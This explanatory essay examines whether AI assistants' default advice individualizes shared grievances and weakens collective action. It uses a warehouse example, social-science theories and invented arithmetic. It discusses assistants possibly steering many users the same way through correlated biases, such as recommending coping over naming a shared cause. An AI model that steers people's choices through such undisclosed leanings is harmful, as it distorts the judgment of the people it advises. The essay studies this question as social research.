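# Does advice from AI assistants turn shared grievances into private coping?

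## The claim and the steps it depends on

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose systems that answer questions and write text in reply to ordinary language. People use them for code and homework, and also for advice about work, rent, debt and family. Some of these problems have causes that many people share, such as an employer's pay rule or a rent rise across a whole building. Several critics argue that assistants treat such problems as the individual's to manage, and that doing so across millions of conversations could weaken unions, tenants' groups and political movements. Other researchers expect the reverse, because an assistant can explain people's rights and draft their complaints at almost no cost.

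AI assistants have enough users for either effect to matter. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company's total as 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Meta's latest figure for Meta AI, from May 2025, is also 1 billion monthly users. SpaceX's share-offering filing lists 117 million monthly users for Grok as of March 2026. Anthropic publishes no total for Claude.

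These counts are on the high side. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares them with estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that measures app use. In May 2026 Sensor Tower put Gemini at 662 million monthly users, when Google was announcing 900 million, and Claude at about 245 million. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that a person with two accounts or devices can be counted twice, which OpenAI's own research acknowledges. As a separate check for the United States, Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey which found that about half of adults use AI chatbots. If one in a thousand of OpenAI's weekly users asked about a shared grievance, that would still be roughly a million people a week. User totals don't measure what people ask, so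 the true share could be higher or lower.

### Forty workers and a lost break

Suppose a warehouse with forty workers has always paid them for the two fifteen-minute breaks in each shift, and management announces that it will stop doing so from Monday. Each worker has five shifts a week, so each will lose two and a half hours' pay a week, and the forty together will lose a hundred hours' pay. That evening each of them, at home and without telling the others, describes the problem to an AI assistant and asks what to do.

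The lost breaks are a collective grievance, meaning a complaint with a cause that many people share and that someone could remove by acting on an institution, an employer, a landlord or a law. A worker's response falls roughly into one of four categories.

She may turn to individual coping, which means managing one's own feelings, habits or circumstances while the cause of the problem stays in place. For example, she trims her budget, brings a bigger lunch, and tries not to lie awake over it. She may leave and look for a warehouse that pays for breaks. She may make an individual claim, which is a formal demand by one person alone, such as a grievance filed with the personnel department or a case before an employment tribunal. Or she may take collective action, which means acting with or for a group to change its situation. That could be as small as asking two colleagues whether they want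 to write a joint letter, or as large as a strike.

People can exercise political voice, the expression of demands or opinions to those who hold power, individually or collectively. A worker might write to her legislator about the law on breaks, or forty workers might sign a petition. Individual actions can also affect the whole group. A single tribunal case can end with the company restoring paid breaks for everybody, and if fifteen people quit in a month, management may reconsider even if the workers never met. Private and collective remedies therefore overlap, and a study that counts only strikes and union drives will miss other ways of addressing shared grievances.

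### The five steps

The worry about assistants is a chain of five claims:

1. People bring collective grievances to assistants.
2. Default replies individualize those grievances more than the advice people would otherwise get.
3. The replies change what people do.
4. Some of what the replies displace would have been collective action.
5. The shifts add up across many conversations and do not cancel out.

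Even the first step is complicated, because a worker may write only that she is exhausted and short of money, with no sign that thirty-nine others have the same problem. A union official would notice when a third person came in with the same story. An assistant usually sees only one conversation, so it has to infer from a few sentences that the grievance is shared, or ask.

A default reply is what an assistant gives when no one has instructed it to take a side or to persuade. The reply individualizes a problem when it places the cause or the remedy in the person who has it. It can individualize the remedy alone. For example, an assistant might say plainly that the company has cut the workers' pay and then offer only a household budget. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) reports something similar in relationship advice, where models recommended "communication" on posts where human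 advisers said the writer should leave.

The claim depends on how assistants' advice compares with the advice people would otherwise get. Without an assistant, the warehouse worker might have asked a shop steward, a sister, a search engine or nobody. Some of those would also have told her to keep her head down. Newspaper advice columns, too, answer one letter-writer at a time. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes a study in which participants rated ChatGPT's answers to fifty dilemmas from such columns as more balanced, empathetic and helpful than the columnists' own, though they still preferred to take their own problems to a human. If assistants mostly replace advice columns, the lean towards individual remedies could be real but not new. If they replace a conversation in the canteen, more is at stake, because that conversation is how the forty learn that they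 share a grievance.

The claim also depends on whether a reply changes what people do. People often ignore advice, and a worker who fears for her job may read an excellent paragraph on organizing and do nothing about it. As an invented example of how the steps combine, suppose all forty workers ask, and ten get a more individual answer than they would have had elsewhere. If two of those ten act on it, and one of the two would otherwise have signed a joint letter to management, the letter loses one signature.

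How much one person's change in behavior matters depends on what everyone else does. If the organizers will deliver the letter only with ten names and one of the ten workers drops out, the letter is never delivered, so a small change in one person's behavior has prevented the whole collective action. But the assistant may also have told a worker who would otherwise have kept quiet that the change the letter objects to breaks her contract. If she signs, there are ten names again. The last step in the argument is the claim that such gains do not make up for the losses. One reason to take it seriously is homogenization, a fall in the variety of views or expression across many people's texts. Forty workers who asked their sisters and shop stewards would have heard somewhat different answers, some timid and some angry. A few assistants with similar habits would err in the same direction each time,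 so their errors would not average out.

### Who holds the worry

Social theorists discussed the idea that private troubles can hide public causes long before AI. Its most developed recent application to digital advice is Elizabeth Cotton's book *UberTherapy* (2025). Cotton teaches at the University of Leicester. She has worked as a psychotherapist in Britain's National Health Service and as head of education for a global union federation, according to MuchBetter.Help's *Stories of UberTherapy* (2026), the home page of a podcast she co-hosts.

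Cotton writes about online platforms that sell therapy. In 2008 the health service introduced a program for anxiety and depression that soon came to mean short courses of cognitive behavioral therapy, which treats distress by changing thoughts and habits, delivered mostly online. *Psycho-platforms*, Younis's (2026) review of her book, quotes her objection that the program put responsibility for distress "firmly on the individual and their negative thinking" rather than on austerity and the financial crisis. The treatment was also easy to automate because it was short and scripted, so platforms and then AI followed. In *Algorithmic Defenses Against Thinking*, Cotton adds that when the product fails to bring recovery, patients and therapists blame themselves rather than the business model. She says the companies intend this, but her essay offers no evidence that they do.

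One example in the review is Younis, a therapist who had recently taken hospitality shifts for the first time in ten years to make ends meet. She had assumed that she was running her practice wrongly. Then she read Cotton's 2024 survey, in which 14 per cent of the therapists who responded relied on income-based benefits and 30 per cent saw no future in the profession, and she stopped seeing her income as a personal failing. This is only one person's account, but it shows that learning about other people's circumstances can change how someone understands a private complaint. An assistant could have told her about the survey as easily as it could have given her a plan for attracting more clients, and the dispute is about which it would usually do.

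Writers on social movements make a much stronger claim than Cotton. An essay published by ZNetwork, a reader-funded political site, borrows Marx's idea that discontent begins when a worker's own experience collides with the conditions of her work. The essay argues that chatbots have no experience and recombine what other people have already written, so people who leave even "the articulation of discontent" to them may lose the sense that anything is wrong. On this view the harm lies in handing over the thinking, so it would occur even if the assistant recommended a strike. The claim is also harder to believe in the warehouse case, where the payslip will be two and a half hours short whatever anyone has typed.

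Mad in America's *How Chatbots Deepen the Mental Health Crisis* argues that chatbots recast distress as a technical problem and draw attention away from its social and economic roots. One contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* makes a similar argument about public money. Colleagues tell this contributor that AI clinicians are necessary because there are no people for the jobs, but the contributor argues that the institutions that could help need funds to train professionals and build communities. Economists and psychologists would recognize this as crowding out, in which the availability of one remedy reduces support for another, or effort towards it. Bertina and Shakeri, who work at an AI company, trace the problem to social and economic structures that "individualize and commodify loneliness and care" before anyone opens an app. They argue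 that assistants fit an existing habit because they are cheap, always available and apparently free of judgment.

All these writers argue from theory, from clinical work or from the business of therapy. None compares people who consulted an assistant with people who did not, to see who later joined any collective effort. Most also write about distress, and an assistant may reply differently to a dispute over pay than to a message about despair.

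### The opposing expectation

A warehouse worker without a union who wanted to know whether the company could stop paying for breaks used to have to pay a lawyer, queue at an advice office or spend an evening reading the statute. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from obstacles like these. It takes demanding work to turn a grievance into a form that an institution will recognize, such as a petition, a complaint, an appeal or an email to an official. Language models are good at the parts that put people off, such as explaining the rule, summarizing the notice and producing the draft. The paper does not claim that the advice is reliably correct.

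There is some evidence that such explanations can change how workers see their position. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested written arguments against beliefs that play down the risks of gig work. Arguments written by a language model changed workers' beliefs about as much as arguments from experts did, and the paper concludes that the technique could inform workers at scale. But researchers had set the model to correct misconceptions, so the result shows what an assistant could do for the forty and is little evidence of how it replies by default. The law also limits what workers can do once their beliefs change, because, as the paper notes, gig workers classed as independent contractors have no legal right to unionize or bargain collectively.

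Campos-Castillo (2026), in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, gives reasons to expect that chatbots could either reduce or increase community involvement. A flattering AI companion might relieve loneliness so well that people withdraw from their communities and make less effort to improve their surroundings. But a sociological theory of resource substitution holds that people gain most from a resource when they have few alternatives to it. By that reasoning, a worker with no union, savings or lawyer in the family has the most to gain from an assistant. Developers could design chatbots that point her to local groups and opportunities for civic participation.

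Much of the help the optimists describe is with individual claims, which depend on an existing right. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), law can set minimum rights, while collective bargaining turns them into enforceable rules for a particular workplace. If local law requires paid breaks at the warehouse, one well-drafted complaint may win them back for everyone. If it doesn't, an assistant that explains the law accurately to forty workers will tell each of them that they have no case, and only pressure on the employer could restore the money. The same paper mentions a union's "digital clubhouse", where scattered workers can get advice, elect representatives and discuss conditions out of the employer's sight. A worker who goes there for advice also meets others with the same problem, while one who gets advice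 in a private chat still needs someone to introduce them.

### Why coping is not the issue

Coping is often the right advice. The worker has a shift in the morning whatever happens to the breaks, and she may have a child to feed on the smaller wage. People can lose their jobs for organizing, and some causes of grievances will not change for years. Cognitive reappraisal, which means changing how one feels about an event by changing how one thinks about it, can help her sleep without her giving up any claim on the company, and being rested may even make her a better organizer.

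Younis makes a related defense of therapy. She writes that people on the left often accuse it of individualizing social problems, but that it happens in a relationship with another person, which teaches something about depending on others. In the same review she calls for therapists to have proper pay, sick leave and holidays. Her position leaves room for both care for the person and demands on the employer.

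Whether the advice displaces a collective response therefore depends on what a worker would have done if she had not asked for it. Imagine that thirty of the forty workers receive sensible advice about budgeting and stress, and follow it. If all thirty would otherwise have gone to bed angry and turned up on Monday as usual, the advice has done them some good without harming the group. But perhaps eight of them would have stayed behind after the shift to talk. The transcripts could be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about similar workers who got different advice, or none.

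## Theories of how private complaints become collective demands

Eight workers need more than anger to stay after a shift and talk. They also have to think that management caused the lost pay, suspect that their colleagues think so too, and expect enough of them to turn up. Sociologists, legal scholars and psychologists have studied these conditions largely separately since the 1950s. Their theories predate AI assistants, so applying them to the warehouse is an inference, but they help identify where advice could change the outcome.

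### Troubles and issues

The usual terms come from the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who distinguished personal troubles from public issues in *The Sociological Imagination* (1959). A trouble lies in a person's character and immediate relationships, where she can look for a remedy. An issue lies in how institutions are organized, which no one can see or change from her own daily surroundings. If one person in a city of 100,000 is out of work, it makes sense to look at that person's skills and opportunities, but if 15 million are out of work in a nation of 50 million employees, improving any one person's skills will not solve the problem.

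An individual remedy can still work for one person even if it fails when everyone tries it. In a slump, a better job application may get one person hired. But if five people apply for each vacancy, she gets a job that one of the other four would have had, and if all five improve their applications, four are still unemployed. Similarly, if the warehouse has only one Saturday overtime shift available, one worker can use it to make up her lost two and a half hours' pay, but forty cannot. An assistant that answers each worker separately could give all of them advice that is right for each one individually but doesn't help them as a group.

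Mills allowed that a trouble could be widespread without being an issue, if people could still understand it within their own surroundings. If forty workers sleep badly because they look at their phones in bed, each can fix the problem by changing that habit. An adviser therefore has to judge what is causing a problem as well as how many people have it.

Mills also complained that his contemporaries described many public issues as psychiatric ones, often to avoid the larger problems of society. Ordinary people could not solve the troubles that war imposed on them, he wrote, "with or without psychiatric aid". The objection to therapy-like advice therefore dates back at least to Mills. But he was setting out a program for social science, and he offered no evidence that people who see the public cause of a trouble go on to act. Nor did he describe the steps that lead from seeing the cause to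 acting on it.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three stages that a complaint goes through before it reaches a lawyer or a court.

Naming happens when a person recognizes that an experience has injured her. For example, shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis, a lung disease, was acknowledged and became grounds for compensation only when they stopped accepting this as normal. Blaming happens when the person holds someone else at fault and believes that something could be done, which rules out complaints about the weather. Claiming happens when she takes the complaint to whoever she thinks is responsible and asks for a remedy. If that party refuses, offers less or stalls, the claim becomes a dispute.

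Only a small fraction of injurious experiences become disputes. Most drop out early because people don't see the injury, blame no one, or complain to a friend instead of the party at fault. Felstiner and his colleagues suspected that naming, or recognizing that one has been injured, matters most for how much disputing a society has. Naming is hard to study because asking people about their symptoms can change what they notice.

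An adviser can redirect a complaint at each stage. Suppose the warehouse worker writes only that she is exhausted and short of money. A reply about sleep and budgeting treats tiredness as the problem, while a question about whether anything has changed at work might bring out the lost breaks. If she does mention the breaks, the reply can blame management, her spending or nobody, for instance by saying that margins are tight across the industry. Felstiner and colleagues note that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as injurious or to complain about it. They add that counseling may "drain the dispute of moral content". If she is ready to make a claim, the reply can send her to the personnel department, a tribunal or her colleagues. These routes differ in cost, delay and possible remedies.

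Human advisers redirect complaints too. One study found that lawyers typically talked consumers out of complaints about faulty products, partly for fear of offending businesses that might become clients. But another found that in 67 of 82 observed cases, the client set the objective and the solicitor pursued it. Professionals of all kinds tend to define problems as ones that call for their own services, so an AI assistant that replaces them is not replacing neutral advice.

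Law, like therapy, individualizes complaints. People hurt by a defective product may want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product, but a court will usually give them money. A successful lawsuit ends in an order to the opponent, whereas successful therapy may end in a change in the client. Either outcome can be made public. In Chicago, a woman whom police had strip-searched during a routine traffic stop described her successful damages claim on television, and hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. "The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes" argues that she had turned a collective grievance into an individual one by going to court, and made it collective again by talking about it in public. An AI assistant can help a worker write an equally good claim, but if the company settles quietly, other workers won't hear about it and come forward with similar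 complaints.

Their remarks on social networks are the most relevant to assistants. They argue that a collective response to a person's grievance is much more likely when everyone in her circle knows everyone else than when her contacts know only her. When forty workers consult the same assistant, it doesn't put them in touch with one another.

Optimists hope that assistants will draft people's complaints, which in this framework is help at a late stage. Felstiner and his colleagues warned that late-stage help, such as waiving court fees, mostly benefits people who have already named an injury and blamed someone for it. If those people are better off to begin with, the help can widen inequality. Unlike a small claims court, though, an assistant also receives vague complaints that people have not yet named, so it could help earlier if it asked the right questions.

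The 1980 article illustrates its framework with examples but does not test it. It calls for studies that follow people from the injury onward, because people who look back on a finished dispute remember their motives in light of how it ended. It also argues for fewer barriers to complaint, while accepting that recognizing an injury and acting on it is not right in every case.

### Hearing others describe it

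Feminists in the late 1960s developed consciousness-raising, a method for turning private unhappiness into a shared grievance. When a colleague dismissed the meetings as therapy, Carol Hanisch, an organizer who had worked in the civil rights movement, defended them in a February 1969 memo by describing what the women did. Editors published the memo a year later as *The Personal Is Political* (Hanisch, 1970), a title she did not choose.

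Someone brought a question, such as what happens to a relationship when the man earns more than the woman, or less. The women took turns answering from their own lives, then tried to generalize from the answers and draw connections. According to Hanisch, one of the first things they discovered was that "personal problems are political problems".

A woman who argues with her husband about housework in private can conclude that she nags, or that she married badly. Once ten women have described the same argument to each other, it is harder for each to blame her own character or luck, because ten marriages are unlikely to go wrong in the same way by accident. An AI assistant can supply part of this by telling her that many women report the same thing. But if the women meet in person, she also learns who the others are and how they sound when they talk about it, and they learn about her. She then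 knows nine people who might come with her to a meeting with the landlord or the employer.

Talking also changed their demands. Hanisch wrote that her group took about ten months to reach its main ideas, and that if it had followed majority opinion at the start, it would have demonstrated against marriage, makeup and housewives. The group came to see such protests as criticism of other women's ways of coping. A person who goes straight from an assistant's advice to a petition may make a demand sooner, but without revising it through this kind of discussion.

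Hanisch objected to the word therapy because it implied that the women were sick and that each needed a personal cure. "Therapy is adjusting to your bad personal alternative," she wrote. Yet she accepted that the meetings had therapeutic effects. The most important was an end to self-blame, which she called "political therapy". Her position is roughly that people feel better, and act better, once they put the blame in the right place.

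Hanisch wrote as a participant, and the participants were unusual. According to Kathie Sarachild's *Consciousness-Raising*, which grew out of a 1973 talk, the method began as a program among women who all considered themselves radicals. They were readier than most people to see a story about housework as political. Strangers who took turns describing their problems in a warehouse canteen might conclude only that everyone is tired. Hanisch also later softened one of her claims, writing in a 2006 introduction that individual struggle does sometimes win things and may be the best anyone can do when a movement is weak or invisible. Many people who take work problems to an assistant have no union and are probably in that position.

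### The critique of therapeutic culture

Mills and Hanisch contributed early to a critique of what sociologists call therapeutic culture, the spread of psychological language and techniques from the clinic into work, family life and politics. The British sociologist Nikolas Rose argued in *Governing the Soul* (1989) that psychologists, counselors and personnel experts had taught people to inspect and manage themselves. Employers and governments then need to give fewer direct orders, because people pursue health, confidence and self-fulfillment of their own accord. Eva Illouz, in *Saving the Modern Soul* (2008), traced how psychologists, managers and popular media in the United States made emotional skill part of competence at work and in love. Someone who fails at either can then attribute the failure to not having worked on herself enough.

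On this view, a reply that helps the warehouse worker "set boundaries" and "build resilience" is suspect even if it is kind and effective, because if it works, she now manages the loss by herself. The critique is difficult to test because critics can fault failed advice for leaving her alone with the problem and successful advice for reconciling her to it. To make a claim about politics, they must also argue that she would have done something else without the advice.

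One reply is that psychological language also helps people name injuries they could not name before. Illouz herself described how feminists and Vietnam veterans used the idea of trauma to make public claims. After veterans and sympathetic psychiatrists campaigned for it, post-traumatic stress disorder became an official American diagnosis in 1980. A veteran who had thought himself weak could now tell the government that had sent him to war that the war had injured him. The case partly supports the critics, because much of what the campaign won, such as treatment and disability payments, went to veterans individually. But it is evidence against the idea that therapeutic language in itself discourages collective action. Someone told they are burned out may respond by resting more or by asking who set their shifts.

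### What predicts joining

Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, pooled 182 independent samples to examine three psychological predictors of protest. Injustice is the sense that one's group is treated unfairly. Efficacy is the belief that the group can solve its problem by acting together. Identity is a person's attachment to the group, which may be an occupation, an ethnic group or a movement.

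They expressed each relationship as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. By the usual convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

| Predictor | All measures | Behavior only | Sudden disadvantage | Structural disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Identity | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

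The "all measures" column mixes approval of protest, willingness to take part and actual participation. The correlations are lowest for behavior, which includes self-reported actions. A correlation of 0.35 means the predictor accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the outcome, and one of 0.21 about 4 per cent. So if a study shows that an assistant changes how unfair a worker thinks her pay is, we still know rather little about whether she will sign a letter.

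The last two columns separate sudden disadvantages, such as a new tax or a rise in tuition fees, from long-standing ones, such as discrimination against women. The lost breaks are a sudden disadvantage, and a sense of injustice and a belief in the group's power seem to matter more for these than for long-standing ones. Measures of anger or resentment also correlated more strongly with collective action (0.49) than measures of perceived unfairness without the emotion (0.34). A reply that agrees the cut is unfair and then calms the worker down may therefore leave her with the weaker motive.

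In the model that gives the paper its title, identity affects action both directly and by strengthening the other two predictors, perceived injustice and efficacy. The paper estimated these paths from 27 samples (3,084 people) that had measured all four variables. The direct path from identity to action is 0.21, the path through injustice is 0.26 × 0.28, or about 0.07, and the path through efficacy is 0.19 × 0.28, or about 0.05. The three add up to about 0.34. For the warehouse worker, this suggests that a reply that treats her as one of forty could do more to encourage collective action than one that only explains the rule, because thinking of herself as part of the group also affects how unfair the cut feels and how much she expects the group to achieve.

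Most of the underlying studies measured beliefs and protest at the same time, so people may have come to feel part of a group because they had protested. Van Zomeren and his colleagues compared these studies with the smaller number that could show cause and effect. The correlations were similar for injustice (0.37 against 0.36) and efficacy (0.36 in both). For identity, the correlation was lower in the causal studies (0.30 against 0.41), but the difference was not statistically significant. Their conclusion that beliefs cause action is reasonable, but the two sets of studies also differed in other ways, and similar averages can't rule out that action has some influence on beliefs.

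A later synthesis by Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) covered 1,235 effects and more than 123,000 participants. *Cultural Logics of Honor, Face, and Dignity as Moderators of the Relationship* reports that the synthesis found support across cultures, with some differences, for the same three motives and a fourth, moral conviction.

Whom people compare themselves with also matters. In *Relative Deprivation*, Smith and Huo (2014) define the term as comparing oneself with others who are better off and concluding that one does not deserve the disadvantage. The idea goes back to a 1949 study of American soldiers. Military police, who were promoted slowly, were more satisfied than airmen, who were promoted quickly, apparently because the police did not compare themselves with the airmen.

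The comparison can be between individuals ("I earn less than she does") or between groups ("we earn less than they do"). Smith and Huo argue that people's responses depend on which of the two they experience. Van Zomeren and colleagues conclude from their review of earlier work that group deprivation makes collective action likely, whereas individual deprivation is less likely to lead to it and clearly harms well-being. Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, in *Relative Deprivation*, reviewed 210 studies because earlier results were often weak and inconsistent. Relative deprivation predicts behavior better when researchers measure resentment along with the comparison, and when they match group deprivation with group outcomes.

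An assistant can truthfully prompt either comparison. It might tell the worker that she earns less than people doing her job across town and could apply there or ask for a raise. Or it might point out that everyone on her shift has just lost the same two and a half hours' pay. If the research is right, the first reply may leave her unhappier and no more likely to act with others.

### Waiting for others to go first

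A worker who feels wronged, hopeful and loyal to her colleagues may still wait to see what they do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modeled this hesitation mathematically. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before she will, the point at which the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for her. Granovetter illustrated the model with riots but meant it to cover strikes too. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it, because people with insecure jobs risk more by being among only a few strikers.

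In a group of 100 people, each person's threshold is the number of others who must join before they will, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have joined. But if the person with threshold *k* doesn't join, the action stops at *k* people, because the next person needs *k* + 1. The absence of one randomly chosen person reduces participation by 50.5 people on average.

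Now suppose that 10 people will start regardless of what others do, and the other 90 will each join once five others have. If any two people drop out, the remaining 98 still take part, as the table shows.

| Thresholds in the group | Who stays home | How many join |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 … 99 | Nobody | 100 |
| 0, 1, 2 … 99 | The person with threshold 60 | 60 |
| 0, 1, 2 … 99 | The person with threshold 1 | 1 |
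| Ten at 0, ninety at 5 | Any two people | 98 |
| Ten at 0, ninety at 5 | Six of the ten starters | 4 |

The same small change in one person's willingness to join can thus matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on who she is and who else is there. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would describe one crowd as rioting radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker break a window, even though the two crowds differed only in one person's threshold.

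The general rule is short. Let *r(t)* be the share of the group that has joined by time *t*, and let *F(x)* be the share whose thresholds are *x* or lower. Then

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*

and participation settles when *F(r) = r*, meaning that everyone whose threshold the turnout has reached is already taking part.

Granovetter used this rule to show that the spread of thresholds matters as well as their average. He took 100 people with an average threshold of 25, distributed along a bell curve, and varied only the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds differ. Participation stays at about six people or fewer until the standard deviation reaches roughly 12.2, and then it jumps to nearly 100. A wider spread includes more people who are willing to act early. So even an assistant with no lean against organizing could stop an action by making timid and bold workers more alike, without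 making the average worker more reluctant.

The model assumes that people can see how many others have joined, and Granovetter let friends count for more than strangers. In a crowd of 100 where 48 have joined, someone with a threshold of 50 per cent would stay out. But if she knows 20 of the people there, 15 of them have joined, and each friend counts double, she sees the equivalent of 63 participants out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and she joins. A worker can find out which of her colleagues have joined by talking to them. If she talks only to an assistant, she may never learn that enough of them have joined for her to join as well, even if its advice doesn't change her threshold.

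The model also shows why an effect is hard to detect by comparing a few workplaces. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a large population whose thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99 per cent. About 37 per cent of the crowds would contain nobody willing to start, and another 14 per cent would stop at one person, while others would grow large. A researcher who compared one warehouse where people used assistants with one where they didn't could easily mistake a chance difference like this for an effect of the advice.

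### How many participants are at stake

A simple multiplication gives a sense of scale if thresholds are left aside for the moment:

**participants lost = people with the grievance × share who consult an assistant × share of those who get an individualizing reply they would not otherwise have got × fall in their chance of joining**

The following inputs are all invented. Suppose that a million people share a grievance and 30 per cent of them ask an assistant about it. Half of those get a more individual answer than they would have had elsewhere, and it lowers their chance of joining a collective effort by one percentage point. Then

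1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1,500 participants lost.

If 3 per cent of the million would have joined without assistants, organizers get 28,500 people instead of the 30,000 they expected, a drop that a union would have trouble noticing. But among the 150,000 people who got the individualizing replies, the chance of joining falls by a third, from 3 per cent to 2.

The factors follow the chain of five steps, and if any factor is zero, the loss is zero. The third is the easiest to misread because it excludes people who would have received much the same advice from a relative or a search engine. An audit that finds individualizing replies in half of all conversations therefore does not show that this factor is 0.5.

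Some replies will mobilize people, and they need a term of their own:

**participants gained = people with the grievance × share who consult an assistant × share of those who get a mobilizing reply they would not otherwise have got × rise in their chance of joining**

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in ten of those who ask learns something that raises their chance of joining by five percentage points, such as that the law protects workers who complain together. The gain is 1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1,500, which exactly cancels the loss. If the chance rose by two points instead, the gain would be 600, leaving a net loss of 900. A small number of strongly mobilizing replies can therefore offset a large number of mildly discouraging ones, so knowing which kind is more common isn't enough to determine the net effect.

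Thresholds complicate both sums, because whether one person joins can depend on how many others already have. If the 1,500 losses fall evenly on 1,000 separate disputes with 30 expected participants each, every dispute loses one or two people. A dispute with plenty of people willing to act first loses no one else, but one in which each person is waiting for the one before may lose nearly everybody, and one extra willing person can prevent that. The true loss could therefore be well above 1,500, or there could be a net gain, since gains spread in the same way.

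### One adviser or many

People have always received bad advice, but it came from many different advisers. Suppose each adviser has a personal lean that raises or lowers a client's chance of joining, typically by two percentage points, and that these leans average out to zero. Across 10,000 independent advisers with the same number of clients each, the average shift is typically 2 ÷ √10,000, or 0.02 points. If everybody instead consults a single assistant with a lean of the same typical size, the average shift remains two points. Among the 300,000 people in the example who ask for advice, the typical gain or loss is about 60 participants with the many advisers and about 6,000 with the single assistant.

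Real assistants fall somewhere in between. There are several of them, and each can answer differently when forty workers describe the same problem in forty ways. If *s* is the typical size of a lean, *n* the number of advisers and *ρ* the correlation between their leans, the typical average shift is

*s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*).

Adding advisers shrinks only the second part. With a correlation of 0.25, even an unlimited number of advisers would leave a shift of one percentage point, half the shift a single adviser produces. A dozen assistants trained on similar text in similar ways may provide less variety than their number suggests.

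This arithmetic doesn't show which way the shared bias runs, and it could as easily favor organizing. Human advisers also share biases that don't cancel out. If most sisters, friends and lawyers mistakenly advise people to keep quiet, combining the advice of ten thousand of them won't remove the error.

A shared adviser also changes how often groups fail, even when it discourages no more people on average. In the group with ten starters, five must turn out for the group to act, and advice might persuade each starter to stay home 20 per cent of the time. If the starters have ten separate advisers whose answers are independent, the group loses six or more starters, and so fails to act, only about 0.6 per cent of the time. If one assistant gives all ten the same answer, they all stay home 20 per cent of the time.

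The group whose thresholds run from 0 to 99 is more likely to join in full if its members share an adviser. If each person has an independent one-in-five chance of being kept home by advice, an average of four people join before the chain breaks. If everyone gets the same answer, all 100 join four times out of five.

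## Experiments on blaming individuals or systems for social problems

The warehouse calculations assume that an individualizing reply makes people less likely to act together. Researchers have tested versions of this idea without AI since the 1980s. They vary how a news report, survey or policy proposal presents a social problem, then measure whom people hold responsible and which remedies they support. Most recent experiments are about climate change, where the individual remedy is usually saving energy at home and the collective one is a carbon tax, a charge on greenhouse gas emissions.

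### Episodic and thematic news

Shanto Iyengar, an American political scientist, divided television news into episodic and thematic reports. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares episodic reports, which concentrate on one person or event, to a telephoto lens and thematic reports to a wide-angle lens. An episodic report on the warehouse might follow one worker who can't pay her heating bill, while a thematic one might cover how many employers have stopped paying for breaks and what the law allows. Iyengar found that most coverage of public issues was episodic.

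For *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), Iyengar recruited people in Suffolk County, New York, and gave them questionnaires before and after they watched videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. He asked separately who was responsible for causing each problem and who was responsible for treating it. His book *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) also covers unemployment and the Iran-Contra scandal.

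Springer and Harwood (2023) summarize Iyengar's results on crime, poverty and unemployment. After thematic reports, viewers blamed causes such as failed government programs and the state of the economy. After reports about particular poor people, they were more likely to blame the poor for poverty. *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (Iyengar, 1996) describes the same tendency for terrorism. Viewers blamed unemployment on the economy after either kind of report, plausibly because they already knew the public cause, so a story about one jobless man did not make them overlook it. By the same reasoning, a worker who has read management's notice to all staff would be harder to sway than one who knows only that she is tired and short of money.

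In *Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs* (1987), Iyengar found that people's explanations of national problems also affected how they rated the president's performance. Framing therefore had some political effect, although rating a president lower takes much less effort than joining a campaign.

Anyone who describes her own problem to an assistant gives it an episodic report, and the assistant can add thematic context or leave it out. But Iyengar's viewers were judging strangers. The warehouse worker knows her own circumstances, so she may be less inclined to blame herself than a viewer would be to blame her.

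### The i-frame and the s-frame

In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), the behavioral scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein apply a similar distinction to public policy. In the i-frame, a problem lies in individuals' thoughts and behavior, and the remedy is to help them choose better. In the s-frame, it lies in the system of rules, norms and institutions, and the remedy is to change those. Chater and Loewenstein worked on i-frame policies for about two decades and now think that they and much of their field made a mistake.

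Many of those policies were nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options or changing prices much. For example, an employer might enroll staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Nudges tend to have small effects. DellaVigna and Linos, whose work Chater and Loewenstein cite, examined 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals, mostly because journals had published the more successful trials.

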